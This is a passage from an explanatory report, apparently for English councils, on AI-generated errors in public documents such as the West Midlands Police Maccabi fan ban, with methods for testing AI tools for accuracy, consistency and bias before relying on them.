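| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the group orally | Not materially inaccurate, according to Cooke, apart from a colleague's remark about the number of flags burned |
| 10 October | The gold commander writes to the group's chair | Several inaccuracies; some of the information came from an AI search |
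| 16 October | Other officers brief the group orally; it confirms its advice and the chair writes to Aston Villa | The officers do not repeat the letter's errors |
| 24 October | The silver commander gives the group a written report | Repeats errors from the letter and adds more, including the invented match |
| 6 November | Aston Villa play Maccabi Tel Aviv without away fans | |

After the first meeting, the chair told the force that there had been "challenge" to the idea of a ban and asked for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander replied in the letter of 10 October that the disorder in Amsterdam was organised and aimed at Muslim communities, and that people had ended up in the river. The MPs learned that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search, but their report does not identify which parts. The letter also gave the number of Dutch officers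 deployed as 2,000. That figure appears in the force's own record of what the Dutch police said, so it may not have come from AI.

The written report of 24 October followed a public row in which the Prime Minister called the ban "the wrong decision". The gold commander asked for another meeting. The chair wanted information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", and said the group would use the report to consider the issue afresh.

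### Did the AI material change the decision?

The invented match cannot have led to the original advice, because the group confirmed that advice eight days before it received the report containing the match.

The AI material in the letter is harder to rule out as an influence on the decision. The chair had the letter before the meeting on 16 October. The officers who spoke that day did not repeat its errors, but Cooke points out that the inaccuracies would have been in the gold and silver commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. So a false claim can affect a decision even if the decision-makers never hear it.

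Cooke's finding about the oral briefings also covers only what the force said about the risk. The force made another mistake that did not depend on AI. The Home Affairs Committee found that on 7 October the force told the group that Jewish community groups had raised concerns about the match, when it had spoken to the Community Security Trust, a charity that protects Jewish communities, but had not consulted local Jewish representatives.

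The material before the group on 24 October did include the invented match, and the ban stayed in place. But Maccabi Tel Aviv had already announced that it would decline any away tickets, so its supporters might not have attended even if the group had changed its mind.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates police misconduct, said in August 2026 that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". But Cooke dates the decision to 16 October, eight days before that briefing. His chronology is more convincing because his team watched recordings of the two earlier meetings, and the MPs, who also reviewed the recordings, give the same date. Perhaps the IOPC means that the briefing supported keeping the ban.

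On the present evidence, the ban would probably have happened without Copilot. The police had real intelligence about tension in Birmingham, including a call for local people to "arm themselves". By 8 October, two days before the letter, the national football policing unit had told the Home Office that it expected a ban. The conclusion about Copilot would need to change if somebody ran the search early enough to shape the force's original recommendation.

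### Eight errors, one of them clearly from AI

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report. Six of them are below.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They said they deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
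| Over 200 of the travelling fans were linked to the Israeli armed forces | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw one Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver; people also damaged other taxis |
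| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Of these errors, investigators have publicly traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. The MPs saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query, but they did not say which claims. At least one error seems to have been human. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption".

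Cooke attributed the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The errors about Amsterdam all exaggerated the disorder or put more of the blame on Maccabi fans. An officer who already thinks a group is dangerous is unlikely to question a search result that supports that belief. Someone checking the report only for signs of AI might have removed the West Ham match but left much of the misleading account in place.

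### The checks that failed

Whoever ran the search was the first person who could have stopped the errors. The MPs saw evidence that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot. The IOPC is investigating an allegation that a member of staff took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not reached any findings.

West Midlands Police had an intelligence structure that was supposed to validate this kind of material, but some of the information in the written report never went through it. The commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The most senior level of the force still approved it. That approval cannot have involved much checking, since a list of past fixtures would have shown within minutes that the West Ham claim was wrong. West Ham's home match that evening was against the Greek club Olympiacos.

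The advisory group did not catch the errors either. The MPs accepted that its members would not want to second-guess the police, but pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The group's requests for a clearer rationale and then a written report seem sensible, but both went to the force that had made the recommendation, and the group did not test the answers. In the committee's view, this gave the force a chance to "further harden their evidence", to the point of making false claims.

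A council could easily repeat this mistake. If a lawyer questions a weak paragraph in an officer report, the officer may ask a language model to strengthen it, and the new version may contain a more detailed falsehood. Asking the model only works as a check if somebody compares its answer with an independent source.

The force also commissioned a peer review of its intelligence and decision-making from the football policing unit, but that review is dated 21 October, too early to have examined the written report. Officers briefed the police and crime commissioner, and he read documents about Amsterdam, but he raised no concerns about the evidence in his letter to the MPs on 20 November. At a hearing on 1 December, he quoted at length from an official Dutch report that contradicted the force's account, but said he was "satisfied" with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence.

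### How the errors came to light

The written report was not public, but *The Sunday Times* obtained a leaked copy and asked the Dutch police about it. The police did not recognise some of its contents. The newspaper published their response on 23 November, 17 days after the match.

Finding out that AI was involved took longer. When the MPs asked about the West Ham match on 1 December, Guildford attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the information came from a Google search. Meanwhile, someone else at the force told the inspectors that the source was Copilot and called the error "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote to the MPs on 12 January to correct his evidence, 80 days after the group received the report. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. But it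 also found that colleagues knew about Copilot by his second appearance and that he had shown "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

Even if the answer about Google was true, it did not rule out AI use. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* notes that Google now puts AI-generated overviews in its search results and that Microsoft has built Copilot into its Edge browser. Staff can use AI without choosing to, and may honestly deny it afterwards. A council officer will learn more by asking a colleague where each fact came from and opening the source than by asking "did you use AI for this?"

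The discovery did not help the supporters who missed the match, but it did affect the people responsible. Guildford retired in January 2026, and The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* reported that the IOPC would look into how the force obtained its information and what checks it had. By August the IOPC had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and told Guildford, three officers and the member of staff that it was investigating their conduct. It stressed that disciplinary proceedings would not necessarily follow.

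The inspectorate published its final report in September. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) describes recommendations that chief constables introduce robust quality checks for AI-assisted intelligence, and that members of safety advisory groups be told in new guidance to declare any use of AI and always have a person verify the results. West Midlands Police says it has banned AI from similar intelligence work. The Copilot search was already unauthorised, so the ban will achieve little unless somebody also checks the facts.

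Routine audit played no part in the discovery. In the *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, Lynn Joyce (2026), head of internal audit for the force and its commissioner, says her team did no assurance work on the incident and took account of the outside reviews instead. The team completed 27 audits that year, and Joyce gave the organisation "reasonable assurance" overall. But the team gave information governance the lowest of its four ratings, partly because the guidance was unclear and out of date. An audit can find such a weakness without finding the false sentence that results from it.

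### Invented sources in courts, rulings and consultants' reports

In a second English case, a council found the errors. Frederick Ayinde, who was homeless, brought a judicial review against the London Borough of Haringey over interim accommodation. His barrister's written argument cited five cases that did not exist, and it had passed through a law centre before reaching the court. The council's lawyers had reason to check the cases, because they were cited against the council, and could not find them. In June 2025 the High Court held that the barrister had either used generative AI, which she denied, or deliberately included false citations.

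In 2026, a disciplinary ruling at Matjhabeng, a municipality in South Africa, also cited fictitious cases. This is in one way more worrying than Haringey, because the fictitious cases were in the decision itself rather than in a barrister's argument that a judge could reject. The person who loses has good reason to check the cases, but can only do so after the ruling is made.

The consultancy Deloitte had to give a partial refund for a report on the computer system that Australia uses to penalise welfare claimants. The report cited academic work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. These errors got past both the firm and the government department, which published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it attributed to one of his colleagues a book he had never heard of. Deloitte corrected the report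 and disclosed that it had used a language model. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte was involved in another dispute in 2026 over a report for Wellington City Council in New Zealand. A dispute is weaker evidence than a correction, so the Australian case is a better guide to how such errors are found.

Sometimes the recipient spots the problem at once. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) inspects companies that make and test medicines, and the companies must respond to its findings. The MHRA's *Use of AI for GxP inspection responses* (2026) describes responses drafted with AI that cited non-existent MHRA guidance. The MHRA was best placed to recognise that these references were false. A council might have similar luck if a report misquoted the council's housing policy and went to the officer who wrote that policy.

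### Who had a reason to look?

| Error | Who found it | Why they could find it | Had anyone already relied on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police claims about Amsterdam | Dutch police, after a newspaper contacted them | They had policed the event | Yes, the match was over |
| Copilot as the source of the West Ham match | Inspectors, from an interview | They could question staff and demand documents | Yes |
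| Five false cases in the Haringey claim | The council's lawyers | They were on the other side and could search for the cases | No, the judge had not yet ruled |
| False references in the Australian report | An academic | He knew the subject and the supposed author | The department had published it |
| False guidance in replies to the MHRA | The MHRA | It knew its own guidance | The replies were still awaiting assessment |

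Litigation is unusually good at exposing invented cases. Each side sees the other's argument before the judge rules and has a professional reason to attack it. Legal citations follow a standard form, so a lawyer can look one up in minutes. The judge may check as well.

The people who write and check a council report before the decision usually have nothing to gain from proving it wrong, even if they are conscientious. The author wants to finish it, and the manager and the legal and finance officers mostly want it to be good enough to go ahead. The residents affected would gain from finding errors, but they may have just five working days to read a cabinet report, and they will often lack the underlying evidence. A carer can ring a nearby day centre to check a claim that it has spare places, but she can't check a summary of 412 consultation replies without seeing the replies.

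Delegated decisions and case notes are more exposed still, because the people best able to spot a mistake may never see the text.

Most of these discoveries also depended on somebody who already knew the truth. Before a council relies on a claim about another organisation, it can therefore take the simple precaution of sending the passage to that organisation and asking whether it is right. If West Midlands Police had sent its account of Amsterdam to the Dutch police, they could have corrected much of it before the group met. The officer would still have to weigh the reply, because the other organisation may have its own interest in how the events are described.

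### Why the known cases give no error rate

The number of known incidents does not show whether AI errors are rare or widespread. It depends on three things nobody knows: how many AI-assisted documents exist, how often they contain errors and how likely anyone is to discover and report one.

The number of errors that become public doesn't show how common errors are unless we also know what share of them people discover and report. Suppose councils produced 100,000 AI-assisted documents and ten errors became public. If people discover and report half of all errors, there were 20, or one in every 5,000 documents. If they discover and report only one in a thousand, there were 10,000, or one in every ten documents.

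The errors that become public also differ from the ones that stay hidden. In these cases, most involved something that did not exist, such as a match, a court case or a book. Such errors are easy to confirm once somebody checks, and they make good headlines. But if a summary leaves out a charity's offer to run a day centre, checking the summary's claims won't reveal the omission. Such omissions could be far more common than invented sources and still hardly ever appear in the news.

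Some known cases never become public either. In October 2026 the IOPC said it was running two independent investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI. It knew of others that police forces were handling or had completed without referring them to it. The IOPC is a national body that looks for this kind of misconduct in policing, and even its count is incomplete.

A rise in reported cases would not prove that the tools were getting worse. Councils may be using them more, or more people may know to check. To estimate an error rate, a council would have to take a random sample of all its AI-assisted documents, including those that nobody has complained about, and compare each one with its sources.

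## What can be tested before a council relies on a tool?

Before a council adopts a tool, staff can check how often it goes wrong by running it on old or invented records for which they have already agreed the correct answers. Nothing depends on the results of these tests. The council will usually also have to assess on paper where residents' data will go and who could lose out, but it can do this properly without anyone reading the tool's output.

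### Where the data goes

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written account of how a project will use personal data, what risks this poses to the people concerned and how the organisation will reduce them. A council must complete one if the risks are likely to be high, as they often are when AI handles personal data.

*Responsibly buying AI*, a 2025 guide for English councils, explains what a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) should contain. The LGA wrote it with the London Office of Technology and Innovation, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the ICO. A DPIA should describe each stage at which the AI handles personal data, where the data came from, and whether the people concerned would expect this use of it. It should also explain any margin of error that could make the system unfair. Officers have to consider whether they could achieve the same result with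 less personal data, or without AI. If they cannot reduce a high risk, the council must consult the ICO before it starts.

Drawing a diagram of the data flows for a tool that transcribes care assessments can reveal that the supplier's staff may read parts of the transcripts. Some suppliers automatically flag high-risk text for an employee to read, and this filter could pick out a resident's account of being abused. The LGA suggests that councils write an exemption into the contract.

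A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can establish whether the council knows where the data goes and has dealt with the risks it found. It is less useful for judging the tool's accuracy, because the margin of error has to come from a test. If the only figure available is from the supplier's brochure, the DPIA will just repeat it.

A DPIA also covers a particular use of a tool, so one council cannot simply adopt another's. Central government takes a similar approach with Consult, a tool i.AI built to analyse consultation responses. Every department that uses it must complete its own DPIA, according to *Consult*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025.

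### Who could lose out

The public sector equality duty applies to the choice of tool, so the council has to consider equality before it buys. The LGA advises staff to show their equality analysis to whoever approves the purchase, and to spend more effort on tools that could do more harm. A system for managing traffic needs less analysis than one that identifies vulnerable residents. If a tool may affect a group, officers should consult its members or an organisation that represents them.

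In the guide's worked example, a council wants a website chatbot because it is cutting its call centre. Its equality analysis finds that older and disabled residents still need somebody to answer the phone, and that the chatbot could disadvantage people whose first language is not English. The council keeps some call centre staff and interviews four suppliers. Two can't answer questions about the equality duty or the diversity of their training data, and a third can't guarantee that data will stay in the UK. The fourth wins the contract and adds translation.

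An equality analysis done this early is mostly a prediction. It can identify the people for whom a tool might work badly, but someone then has to test whether it does. For the day centre consultation, a good analysis would have noted that many of the centre's users write by hand. A tester could then have scanned a few old handwritten letters and seen that the text came out unreadable, before the council lost 31 replies to the same problem.

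### What to ask the supplier

Most councils buy their AI tools, so they depend on suppliers for much of what they know about them. The LGA lists questions for bidders, including:

- How did you test for bias, and will you give us the results?
- Did accuracy differ between people with different protected characteristics?
- Will you test the tool on scenarios like ours?
- Will you use our data to train it?
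- How much training will officers need before they can challenge the outputs?

LOTI's *Procurement checklists for building equality and data protection into your AI commissioning* (2026) turns the guide's questions into steps for purchases of any size.

The supplier's answers depend on evidence from tests it chose itself, and it may have picked ones that its product does well on. The LGA tells councils to ask whether a supplier could game a test. A tool's accuracy on clear recordings of office meetings is a poor guide to its accuracy on an interview in a noisy kitchen with someone who has had a stroke.

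Averages can also hide a problem. In another of the guide's examples, a supplier reports that 95% of users are satisfied. The council contractually requires the supplier to break the figure down by protected characteristic, and finds that most of the dissatisfied users are Asian women over 75 who live in multi-generational households.

A council has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, when it can insist on trying the tool with its own test cases, on notice before the supplier changes how it uses AI, and on a break clause in case performance declines. It has much less when the supplier adds AI to software the council already runs. The LGA says in its guide that councils should repeat the assessments when that happens, and that deciding not to buy is a legitimate outcome. Parliament has since changed the rules on automated decisions, so councils need to read the guide's questions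 on that subject alongside the new rules.

### Designing a test of the outputs

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out an optional framework that public bodies can use to test AI systems. Boban chairs a network of software testers from across government, and testers from several departments reviewed the framework. He argues that the effort should match the potential harm, so a tool that corrects typing errors needs much lighter testing than one that diagnoses illness.

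If a council wants a tool to sort consultation replies into themes, the officer in charge first has to define the use. "Summarise the responses" is too vague to test. "Assign each reply to one or more of 12 themes and list every alternative proposal" is better, because a checker can tell whether the tool has done it. The definition should also exclude uses that the test won't cover, since staff may be tempted to use a tool that passed on planning consultations for care assessments as well.

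Next she needs a reference set, which is a set of test cases with answers that people have agreed on. She could take 300 replies from past consultations and ask two colleagues to label them separately, without seeing what the tool produced. A third person can settle their disagreements. The cases should include difficult ones, such as a long complaint about parking with an offer to run the centre in its last line. If she adds extra difficult cases, she should report the results for them separately, because they would distort the overall error rate. She should also keep some cases back from anyone adjusting the tool, or they may tune it to those particular cases.

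She then chooses measures. Plain accuracy works when each case has one right answer, but a reply can have several themes. Imagine that her colleagues found themes A and C in a reply, and the tool found only A. It found half of the themes that were there, so its recall is 0.5. Everything it did find was correct, so its precision is 1. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 ÷ (1/recall + 1/precision) = 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 0.67

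F1 gives equal weight to recall and precision. A council might not want that, because an officer who checks the tool's labels against a reply can remove a wrong theme but may never notice a missing one. Recall and precision are therefore worth reporting separately. For a written summary, checkers can count the claims that the source does not support and the points from a list agreed beforehand that the summary omits.

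Boban asks teams to write down their targets at the planning stage. An officer who sets the pass mark after seeing the results will be tempted to put it just below the tool's score. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) reports that the framework's illustrative target is for reviewers to judge more than 80% of the sampled outputs acceptable. A tool could meet that target with almost one in five outputs unacceptable. That might be good enough for rough meeting notes that an officer will rewrite, but it would be hard to defend for care records. A council can also set stricter rules for particular errors, such as failing the tool if it gets a single medicine wrong.

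### How many cases are enough?

Small tests show less than people tend to expect. If a tool makes errors at a rate *p*, and each output is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean test of 100 outputs at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

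If a tool makes no errors in a test, its true error rate could still be about three divided by the number of outputs checked. For a test of 100 outputs, that is about 3%, or 600 faulty notes a year in a council that produces 20,000 case notes annually.

| Outputs checked, with no errors found | Highest error rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
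| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first row matters for equality. If only ten of the 100 test cases involved an interpreter and the test found no errors, the error rate in interpreted conversations could still be as high as 26%. The council may need extra cases for each group that its equality analysis identified.

Results close to the pass mark are also uncertain. If reviewers accept 85 outputs out of 100, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 77% to 91%, so the test does not clearly show that the tool meets an 80% pass mark.

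This assumes that the test cases resemble the tool's future work and that the checkers catch every error. If they catch only half of the errors, the tool's error rate could still be about 6% even when they find none in 100 cases.

### Repeating the test and changing the set-up

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and small changes to its instructions can also change its answers. Running it once with one set of instructions will not reveal this variation.

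Yorke, a researcher at University College London, measured the effect with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. She had it sort 1,200 questions from Prime Minister's Questions, asked between 1997 and 2008, into 21 policy topics. Human coders from an academic project had already given each question a topic. The task is much like sorting consultation replies, except that each question gets only one label.

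She compared eight ways of setting up the model. Her standard setup gave it full descriptions of the topics, a rule for choosing between them and six worked examples. Others left out the examples, asked the model to reason before answering, told it the historical period or the MP's party, or let it answer in free text. A sensible council or supplier might choose any of these.

Judged by accuracy, meaning agreement with the human label, the configurations were almost identical. They scored between 68.2% and 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different configurations. One answer was missing, which leaves 1,199 questions to compare:

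| How the eight configurations labelled a question | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All gave the human label | 717 | 59.8% |
| Some gave the human label and others did not | 215 | 17.9% |
| None gave the human label, and they disagreed with one another | 76 | 6.3% |
| All gave the same label, but it differed from the human one | 191 | 15.9% |

The last row shows that running a tool several times and trusting the answers that match can miss errors. When all eight configurations agreed, they differed from the human coders on 191 of 908 questions, or 21%. They all used the same model, so they could easily share its mistakes.

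Sometimes more than one label was reasonable. In March 2006, for example, an MP asked about a women's refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five of the eight configurations filed the question under law and crime, while the other three configurations chose social welfare. The choice of label affects how much attention Parliament appears to have paid to each subject.

The same five topics were the most common under every configuration, though international affairs overtook government operations in three of them. If the same holds for consultation analysis, a cabinet could trust a list of the main themes more than their exact order.

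Yorke also reran the standard configuration five times without changing anything. She had set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, to zero. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels, and 5.42% of the questions changed label at least once.

When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the standard configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. A supplier could raise its score in the same way by leaving "ambiguous" cases out of its test, so a council should ask which cases the supplier excluded.

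She then tried a rule for deciding which outputs a person should review, flagging any label for which the model's confidence score was below 0.99. The rule flagged 36.0% of outputs in the standard configuration and between 0.9% and 41.0% across the eight configurations. The lowest figure came from asking the model to reason step by step. In that configuration, the labels that escaped review were 68.7% accurate, against 68.5% for the full set, so the rule barely helped. Part of the reason may be that the procedure sometimes read the score from a point in the text before the model had reached its answer. But a council could make the same mistake if its policy promised that officers would review every uncertain output while the software sent them fewer than one in a hundred.

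The experiment covers only one task and one model, which is now old. The models that councils can buy today are much more capable and may well be more consistent. Yorke's original experiment had 17 configurations, but she lost the raw outputs and kept usable labels and scores for only eight. She did the five repeat runs in September 2026, about five months after the original experiment, so some of the difference between configurations and repeats could be due to changes in the model. Her figures are therefore a poor guide to how a current tool will behave, but they give a council good reason to run the same checks on it, which would take a day or two once the council has a reference set.

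The model may also have changed between April and September, because Yorke used a general name for it and the company can change which model that name refers to. The same can happen to a council whose supplier runs its product on another firm's model. Boban advises retesting whenever the model, the data or the surrounding software changes. The contract should name the model version and require notice of any update, and the council should keep its reference set so that it can run the same cases again. It should compare the answers case by case, since the overall score could stay at 70% while a quarter of the labels change. Even if it tests before each update, the council still needs to check live outputs, because residents will always send in material that the test cases don't cover.

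### Changing one fact to look for bias

A council can test a summary tool for gender bias by giving it two versions of the same record that differ only in the person's sex and comparing the summaries. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with real social care records from a London council.

He took social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, each 200 to 500 words long, and used the language model Llama 3 to make a male and a female version of each. He discarded any pair whose sentences did not match in length, along with records that would make no sense if the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. That left 617 pairs. Four models summarised them: Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma (7 billion), both released in 2024, and two older models from 2019, BART and T5. Each model summarised every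 description at six maximum-length settings, which gave him 29,616 summaries to compare.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women in the words and themes it used, but Gemma did. Gemma's summaries used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. They called men "disabled" 18 times and women once. They used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

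Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman could get less help, or get it later, if a summary plays down her illnesses. Rickman did not test whether this happens. A social worker who later visits her may correct the impression, but Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to rely on that.

A test for hallucinations would have missed the problem, because the differences in Gemma's summaries came mainly from what it left out about women. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary included a diagnosis that was not in the original.

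The study also shows that a measure needs testing before anyone relies on it. Rickman considered three programs that score how positive or negative a text is. One gave different scores to records that were identical except for sex, so he dropped it. The two he kept barely agreed (their correlation was 0.09), so he also compared individual words. A council that bought a ready-made bias score might not discover such problems.

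His results apply to short records about older people in one area, and to small models that are now out of date. Llama 3 also prepared the paired records, which could conceivably have helped it treat them alike. Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 than in other models when it summarised Wikipedia text. So a council should not choose Llama because of this study, or assume that a newer model is fair. It should copy Rickman's method, for which he has published his code. The method would also work for ethnicity if testers changed names and a few details, although these are harder to change without altering the record's meaning.

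### The government's tests of Consult

Consult works in two stages. It first proposes a list of themes for each consultation question, and officials can edit this list. A language model then assigns each response to one or more of the themes. i.AI has published several tests of the second stage, which show how much the design of a test can affect the result.

DSIT describes an early comparison from 2024 that used responses to an old consultation. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report the first trial on a live consultation in *Consult Evaluation*. That consultation was about the Scottish Government's plans to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger trial for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), on proposals to reform disability benefits.

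| | Early comparison | Scottish Government | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | DSIT | Makinson and colleagues | Incubator for AI |
| Scale | 200 responses to each of 3 questions | 6 questions, with 6 reviewers | 87,738 responses to 17 questions, with 125 reviewers |
| What people did | Two policy advisers labelled the responses themselves, and a senior colleague supplied the correct answers | One reviewer per response edited Consult's themes | Two reviewers each edited Consult's themes for 17,000 responses; one did so for another 70,738 |
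| Main result | The AI matched the senior colleague's themes 62% of the time; the advisers did so 70–73% of the time | Reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged; F1 of 0.76 | Reviewers left 73% unchanged; F1 of 0.816, against 0.710 between two reviewers |

Reviewers in the DWP trial saw the themes that Consult had ticked and changed the ones they disagreed with. The trial is therefore weaker evidence than it appears to be that Consult's choices of themes match people's choices more closely than people's choices match one another's.

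If two reviewers each independently changed Consult's themes for one response in five, each would agree with Consult on 80% of responses. They would agree with each other on only about 64% (0.8 × 0.8), because each would have made changes that the other had not. Consult would therefore score higher than the humans even if it were no better. Automation bias may also have raised Consult's score, as the typical DWP reviewer spent only 19 seconds on a response. The two figures also came from separate phases of the trial, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between.

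In the early comparison, where the advisers did their own labelling, the AI performed worse than they did. That comparison used an older version of the tool and a small sample, and the two advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time, so the task has no single right answer. The advisers also made procedural mistakes, such as skipping a response, in 29 of 1,200 cases, and took six hours to do what the AI did in three minutes. Still, a council that wants to measure a tool's accuracy should follow the early design and have people label the responses before they see the tool's answers.

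The DWP trial included a separate set of responses from a campaign website. At first, Consult agreed poorly with the two reviewers, with F1 scores of about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.48. In a second phase with one reviewer, the score rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls the findings encouraging, but such a large rise is probably due in part to changes in the themes or in how people reviewed them, so it would be risky to credit all of it to the tool.

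Consult preserved the order of the main themes well in the DWP trial, where they moved by half a place on average. That calculation excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, which is reasonable because rare themes have little effect on the overall picture. But it would have missed the loss of the charity's offer to run the day centre, which appeared in one of 412 replies (0.2%).

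Reviewers in the DWP trial marked 4.5% of responses as making a point that none of the listed themes covered, which would be roughly 3,200 of the 70,738 that a single reviewer checked. Consult had done worse on this in Scotland, where it used the label "other" for responses that did not fit the themes 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added the label, Consult had recorded that the person gave no reason. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes, and they later felt that the tool's original, longer list of themes had covered most of the missing points. Makinson and colleagues concluded that Consult was not good at detecting when a new theme was needed.

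The DWP trial also compared respondents who said they had a health condition or disability with those who said they did not. The F1 scores were 0.819 and 0.815, and reviewers changed 27.0% and 27.6% of the responses. On a sample of this size, that is good evidence that Consult treated the two groups alike overall. Because the groups were based on a single yes-or-no question, we can't tell from this comparison whether Consult worked as well for people with a learning disability, who may write quite differently from people with back pain.

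It is unclear which model produced these scores. The transparency record names GPT-4o but gives only the version of the connection to it, not of the model itself, and neither report on the live trials names a model. A council that wanted to rely on the DWP result could not be sure it was getting the same system.

Greater Cambridge Shared Planning spent 18 months developing and testing a similar tool, PlanAI, with the University of Liverpool to analyse responses to consultations on local plans. It then received £45,000 to try the tool with five other authorities (including Hull and Tameside), which differed in size, consultation platform and stage of plan-making, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026). That variety is valuable because a tool can easily depend on how its first user lays out a spreadsheet. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support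 faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that PlanAI helped most with large numbers of responses, and worked best when the authority had well-structured data and officers checked the results.

### Who sets the standard?

In England, a council mostly has to decide for itself how good a tool must be before relying on it. Yorke read 37 documents that set out what public bodies should do about AI, 19 from UK-level bodies and 18 from EU institutions. She coded them with the help of an AI tool and checked every entry herself.

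Both sets of documents call for organisations to test AI before using it, monitor it, retest it after changes and have people review outputs when the stakes are high. They are less specific about what counts as passing. The UK government's AI Playbook says public bodies should choose objective measures but sets no threshold. A guide by several national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times but does not specify how much the answers may vary. The 80% mark in Boban's framework is only an illustration. None of the passages Yorke cites addresses how leaving out disputed cases raises a score.

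The EU puts more of the work on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Under the AI Act, amended in 2026, the provider of a high-risk system must test it against measures and thresholds defined in advance, make sure it performs consistently, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. A public body that uses such a system must follow those instructions, give oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and stop using the system in certain circumstances. By contrast, the UK's template for transparency records lets a public body leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products.

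The difference is smaller than it appears. EU providers still choose their own measures and pass marks, and for many high-risk uses they assess their own compliance. The duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a tool that sorts consultation replies would probably not qualify. A public body that builds its own classifier on a bought-in model can become the provider. Yorke also studied what the documents require, which may differ from what organisations do.

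The EU's rules for public bodies do not apply to English councils. But a supplier that sells a high-risk system in the EU has to prepare accuracy figures and instructions for its customers there, and an English council can ask for the same documents. The council will still need its own test cases, and many councils have nobody whose job is to build them. In November 2025 the LGA invited bids to develop a toolkit for this purpose (*AI Evaluation Toolkit for Local Authorities*, 2025). Until councils have such a toolkit, those buying the same product could share one reference set, with each adding a few dozen cases from its own residents.

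## How well do officers catch errors in AI drafts?

A council can learn roughly how often a tool makes errors by testing it before buying it. Most council policies make the officers who use the tool responsible for finding the errors that remain. Officers do catch some errors, including serious ones, but in experiments people also accept many wrong suggestions, even on questions they could have answered correctly without help. How well officers catch errors depends a lot on whether they can compare the draft with the source, or with a clear memory of it.

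Rules differ on whether officers must edit AI drafts. Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland uses Magic Notes across its social work service, and staff must edit every note before they copy it into the case system. Stephen Morgan, the council's chief social work officer, explained this rule in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. MHCLG plans a looser rule for Local Transcribe, under which users will review each draft and edit it "if necessary". The looser rule may be more sensible, because officers can meet a compulsory editing rule with a trivial change, such as moving a comma.

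### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The best UK evidence on how officers check AI drafts is *Scribe and prejudice?*, published in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that researches how data and AI affect society. The institute's researchers studied AI transcription tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on social care. They did 39 interviews. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, told the CELCIS webinar that most were with social workers who used the tools and the rest were with managers and technical experts.

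Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* describes a social worker who found that an AI tool's record "indicated that there was suicidal ideation", although the client had never mentioned suicide. The social worker removed the claim before filing the note, but told researchers that it "could have had implications further on down the road".

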